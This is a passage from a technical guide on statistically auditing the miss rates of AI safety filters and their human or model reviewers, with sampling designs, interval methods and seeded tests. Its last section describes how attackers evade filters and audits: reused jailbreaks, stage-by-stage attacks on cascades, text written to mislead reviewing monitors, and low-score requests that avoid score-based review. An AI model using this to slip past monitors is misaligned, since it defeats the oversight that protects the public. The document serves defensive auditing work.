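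The loss of precision can be severe. For example, the accepted cases might contain 47 misses, of which 20 look suspicious and have a 1 in 2 chance of being selected, while 27 are well disguised and have a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the auditor selects each case independently, about 97% of samples will contain none of the disguised misses. In those samples the estimate averages 20, with an apparent standard error of about 4.5. In the other 3%, each disguised miss selected adds 1,000 to the estimate. The design is unbiased because the estimate averages 47 over all samples, but the auditor draws only one sample and will probably be confident in an estimate less than half the true number.

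Strata can limit this kind of damage. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a design in which the auditor sorts cases into strata, allocates labels to the strata in proportion to their size, and then samples within each stratum with unequal chances. One of the paper's tests used 342,035 cases from a private dataset, of which a classifier had misclassified 0.44%. With 500 labels, strata alone were 2.6 times as efficient as simple random sampling, unequal chances alone 4.2 times, and the combination 6.3 times. The combination therefore needed about a sixth as many labels here as simple random sampling would for the same mean squared error.

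Combining strata with unequal chances isn't always best. With 2,500 labels from the same dataset, unequal chances alone did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error. On a small breast cancer dataset, unequal chances alone did worse than simple random sampling, but adding strata made them do better than it. On handwritten digits, adding strata made the result worse when there were 80 labels.

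Marsigli and Lopez de Haro avoid Neyman's allocation because estimating Sₕ would take many labels. Wei and colleagues found pilots worthwhile, but at a miss rate of about 4%. For a filter with far fewer misses, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's objection outweighs that finding, though an auditor can often guess the allocation reasonably well from earlier audits without a pilot.

### Active testing

Active testing is a form of unequal sampling that uses a second model, called the surrogate, to help choose the cases. The surrogate predicts the correct label for each case, and cases where its prediction differs from the output of the model under test get a higher probability of selection. In a filter audit, these would be accepted cases that the surrogate labels harmful. The selection probabilities can change as correct labels come in.

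Because such a sample is full of difficult cases, its plain average overstates the error rate. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a correction that Farquhar and colleagues developed. If the auditor will label M out of N cases, the mth case drawn gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q was its chance of being the next case chosen. The estimated error rate is the average of v × error over the M cases. If every remaining case is equally likely to come next, v is 1 and the formula gives a plain average. With 1,000 cases and 100 labels, the first case drawn gets a weight of 0.19 if its chance was ten times the average, and 9.1 if it was a tenth of the average. These weights keep the estimate unbiased however good or bad the surrogate is.

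Berrada and colleagues reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for large language models by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples at the start and never updating it. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the model under test. On text-classification tasks, including hate speech detection, the method typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% for the same number of labels.

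The method failed in one setting because of bad labels. The researchers checked the 45 examples where the tested model's prediction was furthest from the recorded label and found that 75% of those labels were wrong. When they removed examples like these, the failure disappeared. An active audit would similarly send reviewers to the cases where the filter and the surrogate disagree, and reviewers' mistakes on those cases could do more harm than mistakes in a random sample.

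The researchers also estimated the method's error from a single run by resampling that run's labels. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

Liu and colleagues found that a version of this method did no better than random sampling when models wrote full answers instead of choosing a label. They attribute this to the weights. If the surrogate is confident about a case that the tested model gets wrong, that case has a small chance of selection and a very large weight. Their alternative is to ask a small model each question ten times, sort the questions into strata by how much the answers differ in meaning, and allocate labels using a version of Neyman's rule. This needed 15% to 28% fewer labels across four benchmarks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave as good an estimate as 30.

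Their rule adds a constant of 0.75 to every estimated Sₕ so that no stratum gets too few samples. This is sensible for exam questions, where models often fail and Sₕ can approach 0.5. In a filter audit, Sₕ is often below 0.05, so the constant would far outweigh the differences between strata and make the allocation nearly proportional again.

### An invented audit of Anthropic's cascade

The following audit uses the traffic shares that Cunningham and colleagues reported from their shadow deployment. Everything the reviewers find is invented.

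| Route | Exchanges | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed | Weight of each | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at stage one | 945,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 47.25 | 47 |
| Escalated, then accepted | 54,500 | 5,000 | 10 | 10.9 | 109 |
| Rejected | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

The estimated recall is 200 / (200 + 47 + 109), or 56%. Precision is 200 / 500, or 40%, with no sampling error because the reviewers read every rejection. Reading them all was the right choice because Neyman's rule would have allocated about 670 labels to this stratum, more than it contains.

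Pooling the two samples of accepted exchanges without weights would have given 440 misses and a recall of 31%.

By these estimates, stage one escalated 87% of the harmful exchanges, and the system rejected 65% of those. Most of the misses would be at stage two, so the operator should improve that stage first. But the estimate of 47 misses at stage one depends on a single exchange.

The exact 95% interval for stage one is wide because the sample contained only one miss. Its lower end is the miss rate at which a sample of 20,000 would contain at least one miss only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would contain at most one miss only 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 1 to 263 misses for stage one and from about 52 to 200 for the escalated exchanges. Since the intervals overlap, the operator cannot tell from the audit which stage lets more harmful exchanges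 through.

Uncertainty at stage one has the larger effect on recall. With the escalated misses held at 109, recall ranges from 35% to 65%, depending on the number missed at stage one. With the stage-one misses held at 47, it ranges from 45% to 67%. If both numbers are uncertain, the range is 30% to 79%, with at least 90% confidence. About two-thirds of the variance in the total number of misses comes from stage one.

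One more miss at stage one would lower the estimated recall from 56% to 50%, while one more among the escalated exchanges would lower it only to 54%.

### Where the next labels should go

Uncertainty is greatest at stage one, so an auditor might want to label fewer escalated exchanges and more exchanges at stage one. The table shows how this would affect the standard error of the estimated number of misses, assuming that the true numbers are 47 and 109.

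| Allocation | Labels at stage one | Labels for escalated exchanges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 23,637 | 1,363 | 78 |
| More at stage one | 23,000 | 2,000 | 69 |
| Equal | 12,500 | 12,500 | 62 |
| The audit's own | 20,000 | 5,000 | 57 |
| Neyman | 18,323 | 6,677 | 56 |

Moving 3,000 labels to stage one makes the estimate worse, because the sample of escalated exchanges becomes too small. The audit's own split already gives a variance within 3% of the minimum. A pilot of 50 labels from each route wouldn't have helped to find the best split, since both pilots would have found no cases about 90% of the time. If the auditor had then added imaginary cases to keep the allocation rule from giving a stratum too few labels, the result would have been the proportional split.

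More labels would improve the estimate, but slowly. If reviewers read 80,000 stage-one exchanges and found four misses, the estimate would still be 47, and the interval would narrow to between 13 and 121. To estimate the stage-one misses to within 20%, they would have to read about 630,000 of the 945,000 exchanges.

Splitting stage one by score is a better use of the same 25,000 labels. Suppose that the 5% of stage-one exchanges with the highest probe scores contain 80% of the stage-one misses, another invented figure. The auditor could then divide the labels as follows:

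- 5,000 for the 47,250 stage-one exchanges with high scores
- 11,000 for the other 897,750 stage-one exchanges
- 9,000 for the 54,500 escalated exchanges

The standard error falls from 57 to 40, so the variance roughly halves. With the old strata, the auditor would have needed about twice as many labels to get the same standard error.

This design improves precision only if the misses tend to have high scores. The probe let all of them through, and it may have scored a well-disguised attack as low as a harmless exchange. If the misses were equally common at every score, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 65, somewhat worse than before. That risk is reasonable given the possible gain. The auditor could make a gain more likely by sorting the stage-one exchanges with a different model that reads the text instead of the activations. That model would have to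 process all 945,000 exchanges, but only once, and its mistakes would affect only the precision of the estimate.

Even if the high-scoring exchanges contain most of the misses, the number of misses among the low-scoring ones is still hard to estimate. Each labeled exchange there represents about 82 exchanges, and there is roughly an 89% chance that reviewers would read all 11,000 in the sample without finding a miss.

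## Rare harmful cases and audits that find nothing

In the last section's hypothetical audit, reviewers who read 11,000 low-scoring exchanges would probably find no misses. Finding none would only put an upper limit on the miss rate in that group, not prove that the rate is zero. When harm is rare, the group could still contain hundreds of misses within that limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of the accepted cases are misses. One random case is not a miss with probability 1 − p, so n random cases contain no misses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

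(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Taking logarithms gives n × p = 2.996, so

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

When a random sample contains no misses, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 3 divided by the sample size. For the 11,000 exchanges, the limit is 3 in 11,000, or about one in 3,700. At that rate, the full group of 897,750 exchanges would contain about 245 misses, while the example assumed about nine.

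The same formula gives the number of labels an auditor needs. To show that the miss rate is at most one in 100,000, reviewers have to read 300,000 random cases and find no misses. For one in a million, they have to read three million. An annotator who worked with Wei and colleagues labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour for personal attacks. At that speed, three million cases would take 5,000 hours. At five minutes per case, the figure assumed earlier for an expert in biology or chemistry, they would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

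The rule also holds only if the reviewers recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only a share s, the limit rises to 3 / (s × n). With s at 70%, the 245 possible misses become 350. An expert has to confirm every flag, since even a reviewer with high specificity will flag some harmless exchanges.

### When reviewers find a few misses

The rule of three is a special case of the exact binomial interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, which the last section used for the stage-one misses. If reviewers find x misses among n cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p that solves

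sum from k = 0 to x of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The lower end solves the matching equation for x or more misses, or is zero if x is zero. For rare misses, both ends are close to a fixed number divided by n:

| Misses found | Lower end × n | Upper end × n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
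| 10 | 4.8 | 18.4 |

The first row shows 3.7 rather than 3 because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. An auditor who only wants to know how bad the filter could be can use the one-sided limit, but should choose it before seeing the results.

Many reports use a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when the count of misses is usually zero, one or two. With no misses, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the filter had been proved perfect. With one miss in 20,000, as in the last section's stage-one sample, the interval runs from −45 to 140 misses among the 945,000 exchanges, compared with 1 to 263 for the exact interval.

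If the true number in that example is 47, about 37% of samples contain no misses and produce the empty interval, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true value only about 63% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues give a similar warning about intervals for precision near 99%, where wrongful rejections are the rare event.

### Limits, estimates and traffic

It costs far more to estimate a rare miss rate than to put a limit on it. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

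n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p ≈ 96 / p

This is the calculation behind the figures from Wei and colleagues in the last section, about 2,200 labels at a rate of 4.1% and 96,000 at one in 1,000. In both cases the reviewers have to find between 90 and 100 misses, and only the amount of reading needed to find them changes. At one in a million, they would have to read 96 million cases, or 32 times as many as the rule of three requires. (Strata can reduce these numbers if the misses are concentrated in a small group.)

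Even a very low limit on the miss rate can permit a lot of harm when traffic is heavy. Suppose an operator handles 100 million exchanges a day. A miss rate of at most one in a million allows up to 100 misses a day, or 36,500 a year. If the operator reads 10,000 random accepted exchanges and finds no misses, it can claim only that the rate is at most three in 10,000, which allows up to 30,000 misses a day.

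The lower limit on recall depends on how many harmful cases the filter caught. In the first section's invented cascade, the filter rejected 80 harmful exchanges out of every million. If at most one in a million gets through, recall is at least 80 / 81, or 99%. With the clean sample of 10,000, there could be 300 misses per million, so recall could be as low as 80 / 380, or 21%. Most people told that reviewers checked 10,000 conversations and found nothing would probably guess a much higher figure.

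### Reading only the suspicious cases

Reviewers can find misses with less reading if they focus on the accepted cases with the highest scores. In the last section's example, the highest-scoring 5% of stage-one exchanges contained 80% of the stage-one misses. Reviewers would find about one miss per 1,260 exchanges in that group, compared with about one per 95,500 in the rest.

This is a good way to collect misses for retraining the filter, and the confirmed misses set a minimum for the total, but no maximum. If nobody reads any of the 897,750 low-scoring exchanges, the audit has no data on how many of them are misses. Even if the miss rate falls steadily with the score among the exchanges that were read, that trend may not continue among the low-scoring ones, because well-disguised attacks may have fooled the model that assigns the scores.

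Ranking cases with a different model has the same limitation, because that model can also give a disguised attack a low score. To cover the low-scoring group, the auditor has to draw some cases from it at random, and the rule of three still applies to those cases.

### Seeded cases

Auditors can also put harmful cases into the traffic. A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, placed among real ones to see whether the filter or a reviewer catches it.

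Seeding harmful cases saves the auditor from having to search for them. If a filter catches all of 300 seeded attacks, then by the rule of three we can be about 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of similar attacks. If one case in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of traffic would need about 30 million cases to include 300 harmful ones.

Recall measured on seeded attacks applies only to attacks like the seeded ones. Suppose the filter catches 99% of the kind of attack the auditor seeded and 30% of a kind the auditor didn't think of. If real attacks are evenly divided between the two, the filter's recall is about 65%. Adding more seeds of the first kind would only make the 99% estimate more precise.

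Airports have used seeded cases for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the Threat Image Projection system, which many countries require for baggage screening. The system adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

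The operator of an AI filter could test its reviewers in the same way, by mixing known harmful exchanges, or seeds, into the audit sample. If the reviewers recognise 90 of 100 seeds, their estimated sensitivity to such exchanges is 90%, with an exact interval from 82% to 95%. The auditor can use this estimate as s in the corrected rule of three, as long as the real misses are no harder to recognise than the seeds. The auditor has to exclude the seeds when estimating the miss rate.

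### Rare targets and human reviewers

Reviewers need testing under realistic conditions because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment, people looking for tools among other objects on a noisy background missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. With realistic X-ray images of bags, the miss rate rose from 20% to 46% when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 2%.

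Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professionally trained screeners also miss rare targets.

The rarity of each type of target matters as well as the rarity of targets overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of rounds of Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A filter's reviewers who often see crude requests for weapons could similarly miss a request that hides the same project in a question about farming, if they almost never see requests like that.

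*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 1% to 30% of trials contained a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

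If reviewers miss harmful cases mostly because they are reluctant to flag them, it may help to tell them to flag anything doubtful and let an expert remove the false alarms. Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to people who read chatbot conversations. The experiments used medical scans, luggage, objects, shapes and letters, and few of them tested targets rarer than 1%. Deciding whether an answer about chemistry breaks a policy is also closer to sorting things into categories than to searching a picture. Caruso and colleagues note that the opposite can happen in sorting experiments without feedback, where people widen a category as it becomes rarer and include things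 they would previously have left out. A filter's reviewers might therefore miss more harmful cases or flag more harmless ones, and the operator would have to test the reviewers to find out.

A model that judges each case in a separate run avoids this problem because it has no memory of the earlier harmless cases. It still has any blind spots left by its training.

### Seeds as a remedy for rarity

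Seeded cases can also make reviewers better at finding real ones, because they make harm seem less rare. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Each student did 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T, both with and without 50 extra trials that gave feedback. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the extra trials were included, whether in one block or scattered through the session. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

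The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets the researchers had not seeded. 160 students looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers varied how many of the 50 seeded trials contained each letter. The benefit was largest for a letter that appeared in all the seeded trials, and there was no benefit for a letter that appeared in none of them.

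Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 students, suggested why. The students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with seeding and 68.0% without it, although they inspected about the same number of items before giving up either way. With seeding, they looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently seeded letter.

Seeds in a filter audit should therefore cover many kinds of harm in many disguises, and the operator should keep changing them. A reviewer who sees the same kind of jailbreak every day may get better at spotting only that kind. Sensitivity measured with seeds applies only while the seeding continues. If the operator tests reviewers for a week and then removes the seeds, harm becomes rare again and the reviewers may start to miss more of it.

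Other attempts to use this remedy have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven earlier interventions helped. That intervention, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also caused more false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeded cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case. An operator with money for extra review may do just as well by paying a second person to review each case.

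### Estimating the unseen misses from two detectors

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. In a lake, for example, they catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

An auditor can treat misses as the fish and use two detectors, such as a second classifier and a team of investigators, with an expert confirming everything they find. If the first detector finds a misses, the second finds b, and m appear in both lists, then

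estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose one detector finds 40 harmful cases that the filter missed, a second finds 30, and 20 of these cases are on both lists. The second detector found half of the misses that the first one found. If it also found half of all misses, the total is 60. The two lists contain 50 different misses between them, so about ten remain unfound.

The formula assumes that a miss on one list is no more likely than any other miss to be on the second list. This is usually false, because some misses are obvious and others are well disguised. Suppose there are 100 misses, half of each kind, and each detector finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the disguised ones:

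| | Obvious | Disguised | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each detector | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |

The estimated total is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. The detectors have found 57 or 58 different misses, so the auditor would conclude that only about five remain, when in fact more than 42 do. The large overlap makes the search look nearly complete, but almost all the cases in the overlap are obvious ones.

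Applying the formula to each kind separately would give the correct counts, 50 and 50, but only on average and only if the auditor can sort the misses correctly. The expected overlap among the disguised cases is half a case. About 60% of the time there would be no overlap, and the formula would divide by zero.

Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for estimating wrongful removals on social media for the same reason, describing the resulting estimate as too unstable to be useful. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to be appealed and to fail an audit, so the two sources of evidence are not independent. The error goes the other way if one detector specialises in biology and the other in cyberattacks, because their lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be much too high.

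A random sample would solve the problem of independence, since chance alone decides which misses it contains. But when misses are rare, it will contain very few, so the auditor again needs a very large sample.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have long faced a similar problem. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over all the relevant documents from a collection too big to read in full. Software ranks the documents, lawyers read those at the top, and the software learns from their decisions. At some point the lawyers stop and leave the rest unread. The share of these unread documents that are relevant is called elusion, which corresponds to the miss rate among a filter's accepted cases.

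In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If the lawyers have discarded 900,000 documents, though, two percentage points is 18,000 documents.

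The sample is more useful when it contains nothing relevant. If none of 2,399 documents sampled from 900,000 is relevant, the rule of three puts the total number of relevant ones at no more than about 1,120. If the lawyers have already found 10,000, their recall is at least 90%. Suppose instead that a filter has caught 80 harmful exchanges and accepted 999,500. A sample of the same size from the accepted exchanges, again with no harmful ones, would still allow about 1,250 misses, so recall could be as low as 6%. The test works much better in law because relevant documents are more common than harmful exchanges. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call a share of 1% to 3% typical or even low for legal discovery.

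### Testing until the result looks good

Lewis and colleagues criticise a common way of using the elusion test, in which lawyers keep drawing samples until one contains no relevant documents. Whenever a sample does contain some, they use it to train the software further and continue the review before drawing another.

Each test gives an inadequate filter another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an operator tests a filter every month, and its true miss rate equals the limit the operator wants to rule out. The filter has a 5% chance of passing each clean-sample test. Over 12 months, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the operator stops at the first pass and reports only that test, the stated 95% confidence is false.

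The same thing happens without separate tests if an auditor checks a growing sample and stops as soon as the estimate reaches a target. Lewis and colleagues show this with an example in which lawyers want to find half of a large collection of documents, all of them relevant. The lawyers mark ten random documents in advance and stop when they have found five of them. Estimated recall is exactly 50%, but true recall averages about 45%.

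Their solution is to fix a stricter stopping point in advance. Suppose the lawyers have a random sample of 50 relevant documents and want 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. If they stop after finding 40 of the 50, they will fall short of 80% recall about 58% of the time. Lewis and colleagues calculate that the lawyers should continue until they have found 45. With a sample of only 14, they would have to find all 14.

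Requiring the review to find every relevant document in the sample makes the test vulnerable to a single labelling error and can also be expensive. In experiments on nine topics from a collection of news articles, Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample usually lowered the total cost because it let the review stop earlier. For one topic, the highest cost with 14 relevant documents in the sample was 14 times the highest cost with 30.

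A zero-miss test has a related weakness, because even a good filter can easily fail it. The following table compares tests that would each show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below one in 100,000.

| Misses allowed | Labels needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 75% |
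| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 57% | 98% |

A filter whose miss rate is one-fifth of the allowed limit still fails the zero-miss test 45% of the time. The operator will then be tempted to draw another sample and retest. Allowing a few misses from the start requires more labels, but it makes a filter this good less likely to fail and the operator less likely to retest.

### Intervals that allow repeated looks

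An auditor who wants to check the results as they arrive can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each label. There is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. For an ordinary 95% interval, the guarantee holds only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

One way to build such a sequence is to keep a running score for the claim that the miss rate is at least p₀. The score starts at 1 and changes with every label:

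- for a case that is not a miss, multiply it by (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)
- for a miss, multiply it by p₁ / p₀

Here p₁ is a lower rate that the auditor hopes is closer to the truth, such as a fifth of p₀. With that choice, each harmless case raises the score slightly and each miss cuts it to a fifth. If the miss rate is p₀ or higher, the score doesn't grow on average, and Jean Ville's 1939 inequality implies that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every label and reject the claim as soon as it reaches 20.

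Doing this for every possible p₀ gives an upper limit that is valid at all times. For rare misses, after n labels and x misses, it is about

(3.74 + 2.01 × x) / n

With no misses, the limit is 3.74 / n, compared with 3 / n for a sample of fixed size. With two misses, it is 7.77 / n, compared with 6.30 / n. Being able to look at any time therefore requires roughly a quarter more labels here. To bring the limit below one in 100,000, the auditor needs 374,000 labels without a miss, and each miss adds another 201,000. The auditor can keep going after early misses because they stay in the count.

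The plain rule of three also stays valid under repeated checks as long as the sample contains no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the rule gives a wrong limit only when the first 3 / p cases contain no misses, and the chance of that is 5% however often the auditor checks. But an auditor who relies on the rule has to treat the first miss as a failed test, because discarding the sample and starting again brings back the false confidence.

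Retraining the filter requires restarting the audit, because the old labels apply only to the previous version. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5%, the operator can allow 2.5% for the first version and halve the allowance for each later one. A zero-miss test then needs 3.7 / p labels for the first version and 9.9 / p for the tenth.

Testing many categories at once raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many times does. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each of 20 independent checks has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 39.7%. With 100 checks, it is 92%. An operator that audits biology, chemistry and cybersecurity separately, in several languages, could quickly reach this many checks. It should choose its checks beforehand and publish all the results.

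A count of confirmed misses needs no such correction. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the count can only rise as more reports come in, so it is a valid minimum no matter when someone checks it.

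## Inputs designed to defeat the filter and the audit

Some misses are in the traffic because somebody worked to get a harmful request past the filter, and that person can change tactics after the audit ends. An operator with a good audit result might still reason as follows:

1. A random audit found few misses in last month's traffic.
2. Next month's inputs will resemble last month's.
3. One miss doesn't make another more likely.
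4. The reviewers recognised the misses they read.
5. Harm is proportional to the miss rate.
6. So the filter resists attackers.

The audit result may be correct, but steps 2 to 5 can all be false when people are trying to beat the filter.

### Average error and worst-case error

A random audit estimates the filter's average error on the inputs that users happened to send. An attacker needs only one input that works. Research on attacks against classifiers has separate measures for the two. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) defines them as

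standard error = Pr(f(x) ≠ y)

robust error = Pr(some change δ, no larger than ε, gives f(x + δ) ≠ y)

where f is the classifier, x an input, y its correct label, and ε the largest change the attacker may make. For a text filter, the allowed changes could be every rewording that asks for the same thing. Suppose a filter catches 99 of 100 harmful requests as users wrote them, but each of the 100 has some rewording that gets through. On these requests the standard error is 1% and the robust error is 100%. An attacker may also be able to beat a cascade one stage at a time, which is easier than beating all of it at once.

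*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, lists eight assumptions that the studies it covers rely on but never explicitly test. One is that average robustness approximates worst-case safety. The review cites a study in which worst-case performance fell below random guessing even as the averages improved.

The miss rate can therefore jump without any change to the filter. Say an audit correctly finds 20 misses in a day's traffic of a million exchanges, and the next day somebody posts a jailbreak that works every time. If 500 people use it three times each, misses will rise to 1,520, 76 times as many as the day before.

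An average also hides how much of the risk comes from a few inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. If n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ get one answer each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. If one query always works and the other 999 never do, the average is still 0.1%, but a harmful answer is certain, and anyone who learns which query works can repeat it. An auditor who reads 100 of the 1,000 answers at random has a 90% chance of missing the harmful one.

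Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how risky the worst queries in a large deployment will be. They measure the probability p that each test query elicits the harmful output and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of each score's rarity, and extend the line to rarer queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. An auditor could apply this method to requests that the filter accepted and the model refused, since a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt.

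### Misses that arrive in batches

People who find a jailbreak tend to use it again. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had six red-teamers attack their monitoring system for two months. The red-teamers reused variants of their attacks across sessions, even when they switched accounts.

A random sample of last month's exchanges is still valid because the draw is random however the misses are connected. The intervals from the earlier sections therefore still hold for that month's traffic, but they aren't reliable for predicting next month's.

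Suppose a filter lets through 100 harmful exchanges in an average month. If they come from 100 unconnected people, the monthly number has a standard deviation of about 10 and is practically never zero. If they come from campaigns of 50 misses each, averaging two campaigns a month, the standard deviation is about 71, and about one month in seven has no misses at all. An auditor who examined such a month could judge every exchange correctly and still forecast later months poorly.

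### What reviewers see, and what can mislead them

A disguise that fooled the filter may also fool the reviewer, who can miss the same things. Reviewers should get the whole exchange, including uploaded files, tool results and earlier turns. If the audit software shows them only the final answer or the highest-scoring passage, they may not see the part that makes the rest harmful. Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per red-teaming attempt when a classifier judged the answer together with the question, although that comparison is based on very few vulnerabilities.

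Reviewing models can be easy to mislead. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested commonly used safety judges and found that changing the style of an answer could raise a judge's false-negative rate by as much as 0.24. With an increase that large, a judge that normally recognises 90 of 100 harmful answers would recognise only 66. Deliberate attacks made some judges classify every harmful answer as safe.

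An auditor can also overcount the filter's misses by relying on a classifier that mistakes useless answers for harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes earlier research in which models wrote deceptive answers that only sounded harmful, and safety classifiers labeled them harmful.

Some attackers write text meant to influence the model that will review them. The monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues caught this in 528 of 644 red-teaming sessions (82%). The red-teamers could see the monitor's scores, which most attackers can't, but there were only six of them, and the researchers were improving the monitor during the testing.

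An exchange that contains instructions to a reviewer is itself suspicious, so the audit software can send it to a person. The auditor can also assign a random part of the sample to human reviewers and compare their results with the model's. Suppose people find 12 misses in 10,000 exchanges, a model finds four in another 10,000, and experts confirm them all. If both were equally good at spotting misses, the model would find four or fewer of the 16 only about 4% of the time. Seeded cases should include some attempts to influence the reviewer, because a model that recognises plain harmful exchanges may still fail on these.

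### The same miss rate with different harm

In its threat model for biological weapons, OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to keep probing and using the model for weeks or months to cause harm. A hundred missed requests from one person planning an attack would then be much more dangerous than one each from a hundred curious people, even though the miss rate is the same.

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of graduate-level science questions. It normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that red-teamers had used against the filter. A harmful answer that gets past the filter is still a miss, but one this unreliable may be of little use to the attacker.

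Reviewers can record how much useful detail each missed answer contains and give it a severity score. The auditor then weights the scores in the same way as the misses:

estimated harm = sum over the sampled misses of (severity / inclusion probability)

This estimate is unbiased for whatever the severity score measures, but it can be very imprecise. If one exchange in ten million accounts for most of the harm, almost every sample will leave it out and give an estimate that is far too low.

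### What random selection still guarantees

Random selection is harder for an attacker to evade than selection by score. If reviewers read only the accepted exchanges with the highest scores, an attacker whose request scores low avoids both the filter and the audit. Under simple random sampling, a disguised harmful request has the same chance of selection as a harmless one, however it is worded.

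The operator should close the log before generating the random numbers for the draw, so that nobody can know in advance which exchanges reviewers will read. The log has to include exchanges on which the filter crashed or timed out, or an attacker could escape the audit by causing a crash. If suspicious exchanges have a higher chance of selection, all the others still need a minimum chance. An attacker can still aim for the group with the lowest chance, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

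The estimate is hard to evade, but individual attackers usually escape detection. If reviewers read one accepted exchange in 1,000, an attacker who gets past the filter 20 times has a 98% chance that none of those exchanges is in the sample. The chance of being sampled reaches 50% only after about 700 successes. Finding individual attackers requires a separate search that targets suspicious cases.

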